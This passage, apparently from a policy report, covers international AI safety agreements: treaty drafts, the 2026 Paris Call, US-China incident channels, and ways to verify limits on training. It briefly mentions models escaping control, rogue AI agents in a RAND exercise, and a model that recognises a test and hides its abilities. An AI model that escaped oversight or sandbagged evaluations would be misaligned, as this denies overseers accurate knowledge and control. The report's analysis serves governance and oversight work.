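| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A computation threshold for audits, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Accept audits, and pause if told to | Audits of models, security and company governance |
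| MIRI's draft | None after the agreement takes effect | Obey limits on training and research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers |

MIRI's draft is the most complete of the three, but it is meant for adoption now rather than after a future warning, because its authors think the danger already justifies the limits. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Governments could still keep the text in reserve, though under Chatham House's approach they would have to negotiate the main terms first.

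### Diplomacy by December 2026

The most detailed recent statement is the Paris Call of 9 November (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). In it, developers promise to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Companies and governments recognise the value of quickly sharing information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

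*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories of the declaration. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference. The United States took part in the talks but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

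The Paris Call has no shared risk limits, reporting deadline or penalty. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The shutdown promise is the most useful part because, unlike many existing laws, it covers internal models. However, nobody has to check that the shutdown works.

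Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for it. A year would be very fast for a binding treaty, but it might be long enough for an agreement on notification, as it was after Chernobyl.

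The United States and China have moved closer to agreeing on a response before a crisis. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A few days later, President Trump said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House summit that day, President Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

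The summit nevertheless produced a modest agreement. In matching statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

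On 11 November, Bessent said he hoped to build the channel with China and discuss how to test models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Six days later, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. This extends a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that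 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle how the channel works.

### Would rivals keep their promises?

Rival countries may refuse to commit to limits, and each may doubt what the other reports. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has little reason to accept international limits on its AI industry because it can regulate at home if it chooses. They also write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. Events in November fit this view. The United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent afterwards described America's technological lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

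Supporters of a notification agreement reply that a country gives up little by warning another, and both benefit. Cold War history partly supports this. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow, and the two governments set up their hotline the following year. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, because even as rivals, neither wanted the other to mistake an accident for an attack.

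An AI accident could cause the same confusion. In RAND's exercise, some players suspected that China was behind an attack by rogue AI agents. Talks can also be useful before anything goes wrong. Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That might make Beijing more careful about what it discloses.

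Reporting a threat can harm the country that reports it, as South Africa learned. A government that reports an escaped model reveals something about its technology and admits a failure. Suppose reporting does the government 2 units of harm, while a rival that discovers a hidden escape and mistakes it for an attack would do 20. Reporting is then better only if the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. WHO's power to use unofficial reports raises that chance for outbreaks. Shared monitoring by cloud providers and security companies could do the same for AI.

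A crisis channel also requires the rival government to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI warnings should therefore connect technical staff who exchange routine messages, hold regular drills and can keep working when their leaders aren't speaking.

A useful warning contains facts that the other side can check. Simply claiming that an attack was an accident proves little. If the sender also supplies the addresses of the servers the model used, the stolen passwords and a digital fingerprint of the model's files, the recipient can search its own networks within hours without having to trust the sender's motives. This makes the case for notification fairly strong. The same argument does not extend to limits on development, because a country that secretly breaks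 a limit may gain a large advantage, so its rival will want much better proof of compliance.

### What verification would need

To verify a limit on training, inspectors have to know where the chips are and what they are doing. MIRI's draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, assuming it runs at 40 percent of its rated speed. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations:

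10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

A single hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for a banned training run. Many hidden clusters working together would be more dangerous. Improved training methods would also increase the danger by achieving the same result with less computation, so the limits would have to fall as methods improved.

At a large data centre, inspectors would need to check what the chips are doing as well as count them. Ten thousand H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If inspectors could not account for 5 percent of that work, the operator could complete a banned run in about two months. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If one chip in a hundred was working on a secret project, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95 percent of the time. This works only if the operator does not know in advance which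 chips inspectors will choose and cannot fake the records.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that countries could eventually combine six kinds of check on compliance with an agreement: security features inside chips, two types of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment. Chatham House recommends investing in chips that report where and how they are used, and doing so before a crisis makes them urgent. In the meantime, it suggests that outsiders use models' public interfaces to monitor how they behave. This would miss models that companies use only internally.

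Red lines on what a model can do require a different check, and China's objection to sharing weights matters most here. Both countries could inspect a sealed computer and let the developer load its model. The computer would then release only the test result before erasing everything. Nuclear scientists developed similar equipment in the 1990s to confirm that a container held weapons material without revealing the warhead's design. For AI, inspectors would also need proof that the developer had loaded its strongest model, and that the model had not recognised the test and hidden its abilities.
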